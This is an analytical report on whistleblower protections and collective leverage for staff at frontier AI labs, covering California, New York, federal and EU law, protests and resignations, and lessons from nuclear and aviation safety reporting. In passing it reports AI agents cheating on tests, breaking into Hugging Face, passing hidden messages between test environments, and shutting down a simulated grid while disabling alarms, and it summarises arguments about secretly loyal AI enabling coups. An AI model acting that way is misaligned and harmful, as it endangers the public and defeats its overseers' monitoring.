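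SB 53 covers danger from a *foreseeable* risk, so it can protect a covered employee who gives a warning before anyone gets hurt. A table in the San Francisco Public Press article wrongly indicates that it doesn't. The employee must have reasonable cause to expect harm on the scale the law requires, which is hard to show.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He argued that if too many people were protected, more would use the protection unfairly against the companies, and that labs had legitimate fears about trade secrets. Safety staff are likely to understand the risks best, so their reports should contain fewer mistakes. Limiting protection to people responsible for managing these risks may also make it clearer who is supposed to report them.

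SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to the press, which weakens the trade-secret argument against extending its protection to pre-training engineers. It protects reports only to managers, certain colleagues and government, and exempts those reports from California's public records law. Covering pre-training engineers wouldn't entitle them to tell a rival anything. Some risk would remain, because the Attorney General can pass reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, although the law requires strong consideration of trade secrets first.

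False alarms are a more serious problem, because they take time to investigate and a manager may hesitate to dismiss an underperforming employee who has just made a report. But employees already need reasonable cause to be protected, and it seems strange to exclude a salesperson who has good evidence of a catastrophe.

Even a protected report may achieve little. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the danger involves no violation of the law.

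### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York, whose version is the RAISE Act, relies on its existing labour law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. That law is broader than SB 53's whistleblower protections. It covers people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not they work on safety. It also covers some contractors.

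Illinois passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. Separately, the state's general Whistleblower Act has since January 2025 covered employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A salesperson in a lab's New York or Chicago office may therefore be better protected than one in San Francisco.

### The proposed federal act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would bring a similar standard to the whole country. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

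- a violation of federal law related to AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security failure that could let someone acquire emerging AI technology

The bill would protect employees whether or not safety is part of their job, and it sets no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten. It would cover reports to managers as well as to the government, so employees would not lose protection, as Somers did, for reporting only internally. It would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration.

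An engineer would still have to show more than disagreement with managers. If the managers had considered the danger and taken some precautions, a court would have to decide whether their response was appropriate, and judges have little experience with AI training runs.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, but Congress did not appear to have voted on it by early December. Other AI legislation was also struggling. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Grassley's bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce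 it.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and relatives who might suffer retaliation. But it covers a warning of danger only if the person giving it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has breached one of the EU laws on the directive's list.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. According to Cleary Gottlieb, this protection applies from 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive covered AI staff only if their concern also fell under another subject it covered, such as product safety or privacy.

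The gap between what is dangerous and what is illegal is narrower in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A lab that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law, even if the same decision would be legal in California.

Since November 2025, people have also been able to report breaches anonymously through an online tool run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but protection against dismissal comes from the national laws that implement the directive, and these are unlikely to help someone with a California employment contract.

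EU law protects people who go public about what they reasonably believe is an imminent danger. It can also protect people who go public after an official report leads to no appropriate action in time.

### Two employees report the same danger

Suppose a lab lets a customer try its new agent on a simulated power grid. The agent shuts down the grid and disables the alarms. A safety evaluator analyses the test, and the salesperson who arranged it reads the results. Both conclude that the next version, which the lab plans to connect to real grids, could cause a blackout that kills hundreds of people. Their managers dismiss the concern. The lab has followed its safety framework and, as far as either employee knows, hasn't broken any California or federal law.

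| Law | Safety evaluator | Salesperson | Whom they can tell | Remedy for retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Protected under SB 53 | Probably not protected | Managers, the Attorney General or a federal authority | Court orders and legal fees, with damages in dispute |
| Proposed federal act | Protected if the lab failed to respond appropriately | Same as the evaluator | Managers or government | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
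| EU | Protected with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act | Same as the evaluator | The company or authorities, and sometimes the public | Interim relief and compensation under national law |

The California salesperson can improve this position in two ways. One is to look for a violation, such as a misleading statement in the lab's public safety report, and report that too. The other is to give the results to an evaluator, who can take them to the Attorney General with full protection. The second is easier, but it requires an evaluator who agrees and is willing to take the risk.

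### The first lawsuit from a lab

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued under SB 53. The closest case is Devin Kim's suit against xAI and its owner SpaceX, filed on 9 June under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 didn't cover him because xAI had fired him two weeks before the governor signed it.

Safety wasn't Kim's main job for most of his time at xAI. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), he joined the roughly thirty-person company in April 2024, built its system for collecting training data, and was promoted to lead its research tools. From December 2024 he complained that safety had too few resources. He later warned that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025, after Grok had publicly praised Hitler.

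Kim alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and fired him in September 2025, the week Kim planned to present his findings on racial bias in Grok. He says xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, joined the meeting by phone and objected. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the allegations, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Hendrycks could be an important witness, but he isn't neutral, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which made Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit.

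The general law covers only reports of illegality, so Kim's lawyers have had to connect each danger to a law. They link the warnings about weapons to a federal ban on teaching people to make them, and those about bias to California's policy against discrimination by AI systems. They also argue that xAI misled consumers about how safe and accurate Grok was. The weapons argument looks difficult because the federal ban applies to someone who knows the recipient intends to commit violence, and xAI may say it didn't know of any such intent. But Kim only has to show that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI was breaking the law.

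If the same events had happened a year later, he would probably have been a covered employee under SB 53 after he joined the safety team, but perhaps not while he was leading research tools, even if he had warned of the same danger.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised information about the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. The annual report doesn't have to include warnings from anyone else.

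## Can employees change a lab's course, and will that power last?

The law may stop a lab from firing an employee who warns of danger, but it rarely requires the lab to slow down. Staff who want it to slow down have to persuade its leaders, put pressure on them or get a government to act.

Employees of AI companies have tried all of these since 2018. The table separates actual changes by a company or government from changes only in leaders' statements.

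| Year | What staff wanted | What happened | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme | Google let its contract expire and ruled out AI for weapons until 2025 | Policy |
| 2018 | Google to drop Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China | Google ended the project | Policy |
| 2024 | Freedom to warn about AI risks | OpenAI dropped its exit terms, and California later protected some lab employees | Policy and law |
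| 2026 | Limits on military AI | OpenAI and Google signed deals with the Pentagon | Mostly words |
| 2026 | Tools for pacing AI development | Executives and state legislators endorsed the idea | Words |
| 2026 | An end to the race between labs (Coxon) | Senators reportedly backed a safety bill | Words so far |
| 2026 | An end to Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism | Google promised to ease it | Policy, if Google follows through |

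### Maven and Dragonfly

Project Maven used machine learning to analyse drone footage. After thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in it, Google let the contract expire and published a set of AI principles (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). The protest is the best explanation for Google's withdrawal. The head of Google's cloud business reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and the contract was small enough to give up without much loss. But the protest did not stop the programme, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

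Google's principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. According to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later that year, although Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. Google removed both bans in February 2025.

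The protest still affected Google's business a year later. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and might back out again.

Journalists revealed Google's secret Dragonfly project in August 2018, using leaked documents. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness, and a few resigned. Google told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had ended the project. Staff can't take all the credit, because Google would have needed the Chinese government's permission to launch Dragonfly, and human rights groups and Vice President Mike Pence had also attacked it. But the leak made that outside criticism possible.

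### The 2026 petition on military AI

In February 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its contract. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their own companies to resist the same pressure.

OpenAI announced a deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said its contract protected the same limits, though Turner writes that some analysts found wide loopholes. Google's deal followed in April, after more than 600 employees asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a statement that nobody should use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate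 human oversight, but Google can't do much to enforce this because it has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

Google did pull out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The petition can't have caused this decision, because Google withdrew about two weeks before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic.

Refusing the Pentagon would probably have hurt Google much more in 2026 than in 2018. The government had just punished Anthropic for refusing, and several rivals were ready to take the work. Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied its AI regardless, but thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have held out together if Google had shown some independence earlier.

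### Responses to the warnings about speed

*Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's resignation got a lot of attention, and afterwards many powerful people talked about slowing down. It is hard to tell how much of this talk was a response to them.

Sam Altman said he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had also called for a coordinated pause before the statement was released. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. So the leaders of both companies were already talking about slowing AI development, and staff may have influenced them earlier and in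 private.

State legislators went further than the employees' July statement. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the labs to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. The phrase "pace the frontier" suggests the legislators had read the employees' statement, but they justified their call by saying that AI agents had cheated on tests and hacked real companies. The labs don't appear to have reached such an agreement by early December.

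The federal government was less receptive. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The News International credits the resignation with bringing Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together behind a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk. But the article came out four days after Coxon's posts, and senators rarely negotiate a bill that quickly, so they had probably begun earlier. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill.

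The biggest change to a lab's work in this period followed an accident. OpenAI paused some of its model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The worried pre-training engineer wants a pause, but no frontier lab is publicly known to have granted one because its staff asked.

### Smaller demands

Staff have had more success when they asked the company to give up less. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing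 bill in California.

OpenAI told Curi instead that its policy positions depend on how quickly its technology is advancing. Other sources said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All three explanations could be partly right. In September, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had also tried to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits, so any influence its researchers had on its lobbying was incomplete.

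The change at Google DeepMind is easier to explain. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts. She also made public an employment contract that barred researchers from criticising the company for life. By 5 November, Google had said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) adds that the company is also considering changes to existing contracts.

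In *‘Nice face of the devil’*, Breese (2026) credits Liguori's resignation with this U-turn, and the timing fits. But Google gave up less than it might seem, because British law already voids contract terms that stop workers from making legally protected disclosures. The military contracts that led her to resign are still in place.

### Why a lab might listen

Brookings argued in early 2025 that anyone who cares about AI should pay less attention to chief executives and more to the people who build it. One reason it gave is that these people's skills are scarce, since training a new researcher to doctoral level takes years.

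The article also claims that researchers would use their power better than their bosses would, because researchers hear more criticism, have less pride in past decisions and have less reason to put the share price above everything else. They know which safety measures would work, and they can act faster than a legislature.

The claim about the share price now looks doubtful because lab employees own so much equity. If Samuel Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, researchers aren't reliably more worried than executives either. Dissatisfied researchers can start their own labs, which Brookings also counts as a form of influence. Anthropic's founders did this after leaving OpenAI, but it gave OpenAI another competitor, and Coxon complained about competition between the two.

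Some employees at a lab are harder to replace than others. Turner judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because each team depends on a few stars. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines.

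Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Google still signed its own deal with the Pentagon, and he stayed. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave. But Dean may have made the threat and then stayed when Google went ahead, which would mean that even a star employee has less power than Turner hoped.

Staff also have power because a lab with a bad reputation finds it harder to recruit. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Inside knowledge also gives power to staff who aren't well known. Liguori needed only a copy of her own contract. A salesperson who knows what the company promised a customer, or a pre-training engineer who knows the date of the next run, may be more useful to a regulator than a famous scientist with a general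 warning.

Some people in government dislike this arrangement. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The researchers' demands aren't always about safety, as the 2023 campaign to bring back Altman showed. The researchers are also unelected, though so are the executives they are arguing with.

### How one person can decide the outcome

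A few hundred researchers could probably stop a training run if they all refused to work on it. But each may be willing to refuse only if enough others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such situations in 1978, using riots as his main example.

In Granovetter's model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Suppose 100 researchers at a lab have the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 refuses to work first. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, whose refusal brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have refused.

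If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still refuses, but nobody else will join a protest of one, so it ends there. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

More generally, let F(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or lower. If k people have acted, the number rises next to F(k), and the protest stops growing when F(k) = k. In the first group, F(k) is k + 1 until everyone has joined. In the second, F(1) = 1, so the protest stops at one person.

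The two workforces are almost identical, although an outsider would see a unanimous revolt at one lab and a single eccentric at the other, and would probably conclude that their opinions were very different. We can therefore infer little from a lone resignation about what the person's colleagues would do if a second person acted.

The model simplifies a good deal. It treats all colleagues alike, though the head of a team may sway more people than ten strangers would. It also assumes that everyone can see who has acted. "We Will Not Be Divided" explains why this matters when it says of the government's pressure on the companies, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

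### Pledges to stop work together

A conditional pledge gets around the problem of the missing second person. Everyone in the second group would refuse to work if the other 99 did. If they all promise in advance to stop once 100 people have signed, the hundredth signature meets everyone's condition at once, so nobody has to stop work first.

In 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed that AI researchers pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers across the frontier labs pledged the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A survey would come first, to find out what terms people would accept.

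Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but their names would stay secret unless the pledge took effect. A website would publish the number of signatures at each lab without naming the lab. The proposal follows the example of a group of biologists who agreed to stop working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

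Even a pledge that never took effect would show how many employees are willing to risk their jobs. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* don't show this, because signing it committed nobody to anything. According to the proposal, if hardly anyone signed the pledge, that would be an argument against relying on the industry to regulate itself.

Nobody has found a risk-free way to verify work email addresses for the pledge, and a leak of the names could give a lab a list of people to dismiss or buy off. Turner similarly avoided relying on a large coalition for fear that Google could break it up by offering a few senior members $15 million each to stay.

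With Granovetter's numbers, one person's return to work could lead 49 others to follow. Suppose all 100 people in the second group have stopped work, and the person with a threshold of 50 accepts a bonus and returns. The remaining 99 each have 98 companions, which is too few for the person with a threshold of 99. When that person goes back, there are too few for the person with a threshold of 98, and so on until only 50 are left. The organisers could reduce this danger by waiting until they had many more signatures than most signatories required.

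Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company that promises to pause if its rivals do has to act on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing, which companies seldom do. Counting employees' signatures is simpler than checking for secret training runs, but an engineer in San Francisco would still have to trust that colleagues in London or Hangzhou had stopped work.

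No one appears to have launched the pledge, and its author was not in a position to lead it. In November Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, suggested a strike of two weeks to a month, during which researchers would lobby for a pause. Abu Baker thinks it would have considerable impact even if only safety staff took part, because poor alignment holds up new models. That seems risky, because if the safety staff stopped work and the pre-training team didn't, the lab might train its next model with fewer people monitoring safety.

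### Staying or leaving

An employee who can't organise a walkout may have to choose between staying and leaving. People who favour staying say that insiders gain influence over time, and that someone has to be there to notice an emergency and warn the public. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used a version of this argument. After trying and failing to get DeepMind a semi-independent structure inside Google, he decided to build trust with Google's leaders, reasoning that "you are now at the table" when a safety issue comes up.

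Critics reply that the lab is more likely to change the employee than the other way round. Much safety research also makes products more useful, so someone who joined to reduce the danger can instead speed up development. Labs show their most sensitive information only to senior people and may sideline anyone who has raised the alarm once. Insiders therefore have a reason to wait for perfect evidence, possibly until it is too late.

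The military deal is a fairly good test of the argument for staying, and Turner thinks the argument failed. He argues that if Hassabis had much influence, the contract should contain at least one binding limit, but concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. The ethics review that took Google out of the drone contest suggests that insiders do sometimes win, usually without anyone outside the company seeing it.

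Resignations have a mixed record too. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving, so Anthropic had no specific complaint to address. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and published a New York Times essay about its advertising plans. Only Kokotajlo's and Liguori's resignations clearly changed something, and in both cases the public learned of a contract term that the company found hard to defend.

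Coxon's posts carried more weight because Hubinger confirmed them from inside Anthropic. That took one person willing to leave and another who had stayed, so those who favor leaving and those who favor staying may need each other.

Resignations also change who is left. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees are seriously worried and 50 of them quit. If one in ten of their replacements is worried, the share falls from 20% to 15.5%. The loss could be worse than that, because the people who quit may well be those with the lowest thresholds. In Granovetter's first group, nobody acts if the person with a threshold of 0 has already left. A public resignation can be the first act that sets off the others, but if the engineer leaves quietly for another company, the lab loses a possible objector without anyone learning of the concern.

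### If labs need fewer people

Threatening to leave or stop work gives staff power only while the lab needs them. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how far this has gone. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing power and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on the method, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed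 that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

None of this means that Anthropic needs fewer people yet. For now, AI may even strengthen the staff's position. If AI doubles what each researcher gets done, the company loses twice as much progress when a researcher stops work for a week.

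Researchers have less leverage once AI can continue the work without them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a walkout would slow software progress if computing power stayed the same.

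| Share of research labour done by AI | Slowdown if half the human staff leave | Slowdown if all of them leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% | 100% |
| 50% | 15% | 32% |
| 90% | 3% | 6% |

With no AI, losing half the staff halves labour (L) and cuts progress by about a third, since 0.5^0.55 is about 0.68. When AI does 90% of the work, losing half the staff removes only 5% of the labour and cuts progress by about 3%. Tadepalli uses the formula to argue that extra computing power explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks, and that AI explains less than half. If that is right, full automation may be further off, but the lab's progress also depends more on chips, which employees can't withhold by striking.

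Automation would also leave fewer employees who could tell outsiders what happens inside a lab. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR based its conclusions partly on interviews, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. If ten people ran a largely automated lab, an evaluator would have far fewer employees to ask about a disagreement like this, and the company would have only ten suspects if someone leaked information.

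Tom Davidson and colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead, so a small group might no longer need anyone else's consent. Davidson and colleagues were especially worried about AI systems loyal to particular leaders, perhaps secretly. Similarly, a lab head with obedient AI systems to do the research would not need to persuade a doubtful pre-training team.

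### The few who remain

The table may exaggerate how quickly staff will lose their power, because the formula treats people and AI as interchangeable. Research has steps that AI may do badly for some time, such as deciding which results to trust. If AI does nine of ten essential steps and people do the tenth, those people can still stop the research by refusing to work. They would also find it easier to organise, because there would be fewer of them.

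But a company could more easily choose ten people who won't refuse, and pay them enough that they don't want to. The last employees left might also be senior researchers who strongly believe in the project. Salespeople, recruiters and many engineers could lose their influence much earlier, and the company would lose the objections of people who see it differently.

AI systems could make up for some of the lost witnesses. They can keep detailed records of their work, and a lab could train them to refuse or report dangerous instructions. An outside inspector with access to those records might learn more from them than from interviews. However, the company would control both the training and the records, while a human employee can take what they know to a regulator.

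Staff at Google DeepMind's London office want to use their current leverage to win lasting rights. On 12 November two unions asked a British government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to trigger a ballot on recognising them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot would cover about 1,000 people, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's count. Employees told Steinhorn they need to unionise before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. Google says it respects its employees' right to decide and has acted in good faith.

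The vote had not taken place by 1 December, and winning it might not be enough to change Google's course. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as work on automated killing. According to the employees, Google's legal position is that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. A right to refuse would protect staff from punishment for using it, but Google could still give the work to an AI.

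## What would help staff speak up about risks outside their own work?

The Google DeepMind organisers want a right to refuse certain work, but a pre-training engineer who doubts another team's monitoring needs a way to raise the doubt without suffering for it later, and a qualified person to look into it. Nuclear regulators, airlines and hospitals have worked on this problem for decades, and there is some evidence on which remedies help.

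### A formal review of a disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets its own staff file a "differing professional opinion". The employee doesn't have to allege that anyone broke a rule. It is enough to disagree with a management decision or an established staff position on a technical, legal or policy question. The NRC's Management Directive 10.159 sets out the process:

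1. The employee raises the disagreement informally. If that fails, the employee submits a written statement of the agency's position, their own position and what could happen if the agency is wrong.
2. A programme manager checks that the statement qualifies and passes it to a senior manager, usually the head of the office concerned.
3. The senior manager appoints a panel of people who did not work on the decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the seats.
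4. The panel interviews the employee, examines the evidence and writes a report with recommendations.
5. The senior manager makes a decision and explains it in writing.
6. The employee can appeal to a top official of the agency.

The NRC can publish the file afterwards if the employee wants it to.

This NRC process would suit an engineer who thinks the lab is moving too fast, because a panel considers whether the decision was right. The published policies at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly don't provide for that kind of review.

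Staff who use the NRC's internal dissent process can still lose. In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel that reviewed his case disagreed with him, and the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014. He got a reasoned answer from people who had studied the question, but it took 14 months. In 2016, seven NRC engineers worried about a flaw in the power supplies of nearly all US reactors petitioned the agency as private citizens, which suggests that they didn't expect the internal routes to be enough.

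Having a process for raising differing views also doesn't remove the fear of reprisal. In a 2018 internal NRC study of reprisal and chilling effects, some people who had raised differing views said they had suffered for it, for example through lower performance ratings, and colleagues said they kept quiet to avoid the same treatment. A lab would probably find it harder to prevent reprisals than the NRC, which is a public regulator with no competitors and no share price to protect.

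A lab would also have to work much faster, because a panel that takes months would report too late if the next training run starts in three weeks. A lab could give a three-person panel ten working days and require the head of research to answer its report before the run begins. The lab would need panel members who understand the monitoring but don't depend on the run's success, and a small lab may not have many.

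### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake six weeks earlier. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral recipient. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now works like this:

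1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of a hazard or mistake, with contact details.
2. Analysts read it and, if the danger is urgent, alert the FAA or others who can act. They may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as a receipt.
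4. The anonymised account can go into a public database, where other airlines and researchers can learn from it.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish the reporter unless they involve accidents or crimes. Filing can also protect the reporter if the FAA learns of a violation in another way. The agency will usually waive the penalty if the person filed a report within ten days, the violation was not deliberate, and the person has a clean recent record.

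NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives more than 100,000 reports a year, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that a neutral recipient and limited immunity can reduce fear of reporting. It is much weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. The reports also can't show how common a danger is, because people choose whether to file them.

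Organizations may also collect information without acting on it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that the FAA already had records of more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when planes and helicopters had come close to each other around the same airport.

AI labs have near misses too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign focused on OpenAI, says a team at the company noticed as early as May that agents in separate test environments were leaving each other messages on an improvised message board, but didn't understand the significance. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If an infrastructure engineer could have sent a two-paragraph account to a neutral body that also received reports from Anthropic and Google, an analyst there might have recognised a pattern.

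This remedy works best against ignorance, and against fear among people who made an honest mistake. It would do little for an engineer who complains that executives know about the danger and have accepted it.

### Teaching juniors to challenge captains

In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer knew fuel was running low and mentioned it, but they didn't press the point hard enough to make him land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

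Airlines responded with what became crew resource management, which teaches captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them. In one common four-step method, the first officer asks a question ("Have you seen the fuel?"), then states the danger, then challenges the plan directly, and in an emergency takes control. Crews practise this in a simulator and discuss it afterwards.

Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training in 2001. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators, but the reviewers couldn't establish that it made flights safer. In 2012 Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote published a survey of 1,751 crew members at a European airline, who said they had still kept quiet in about half of the situations in which they thought they should speak up. Their reasons included fear of damaging relationships.

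The four steps would give a pre-training engineer acceptable words for a concern that feels out of place. But a first officer is a qualified pilot who can see the same fuel gauge as the captain, while the engineer can't see the monitoring results and has no authority to take over the run. A lab that copied the training would therefore also need to tell the engineer which person can stop a run, and require that person to reply.

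### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson, who studied unspoken beliefs with Detert, is better known for her research on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. The idea grew out of a surprising result in her 1996 paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

Edmondson studied eight units in two hospitals. Over six months, investigators looked for medication errors by reviewing patients' charts and asking staff, while a survey measured how well each unit worked together. Units that worked together better had higher rates of detected errors, though she had expected them to make fewer. The rates ranged from 2.34 to 23.68 errors per 1,000 patient-days. An observer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then found that the units differed greatly in how openly people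 discussed mistakes, and the more open units had more detected errors.

The good teams probably hid fewer errors, but the study covered only eight units, and nobody knew the true number of errors. In 1999 Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturer and found that psychologically safer teams did more to learn from problems, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors. That study was correlational too, so the effect may also have run the other way, with good results making people feel safe.

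A lab shouldn't treat a rise in internal reports as a sign that safety is getting worse. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, in which firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

It is much less clear that training can create this openness. In 2020, Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts, mostly in healthcare, to improve psychological safety or speaking up. The results were mixed, and many of the studies relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour. In one of the better tests, from 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues randomly assigned 71 experienced anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took the workshop first were no more likely to challenge the others in the room.

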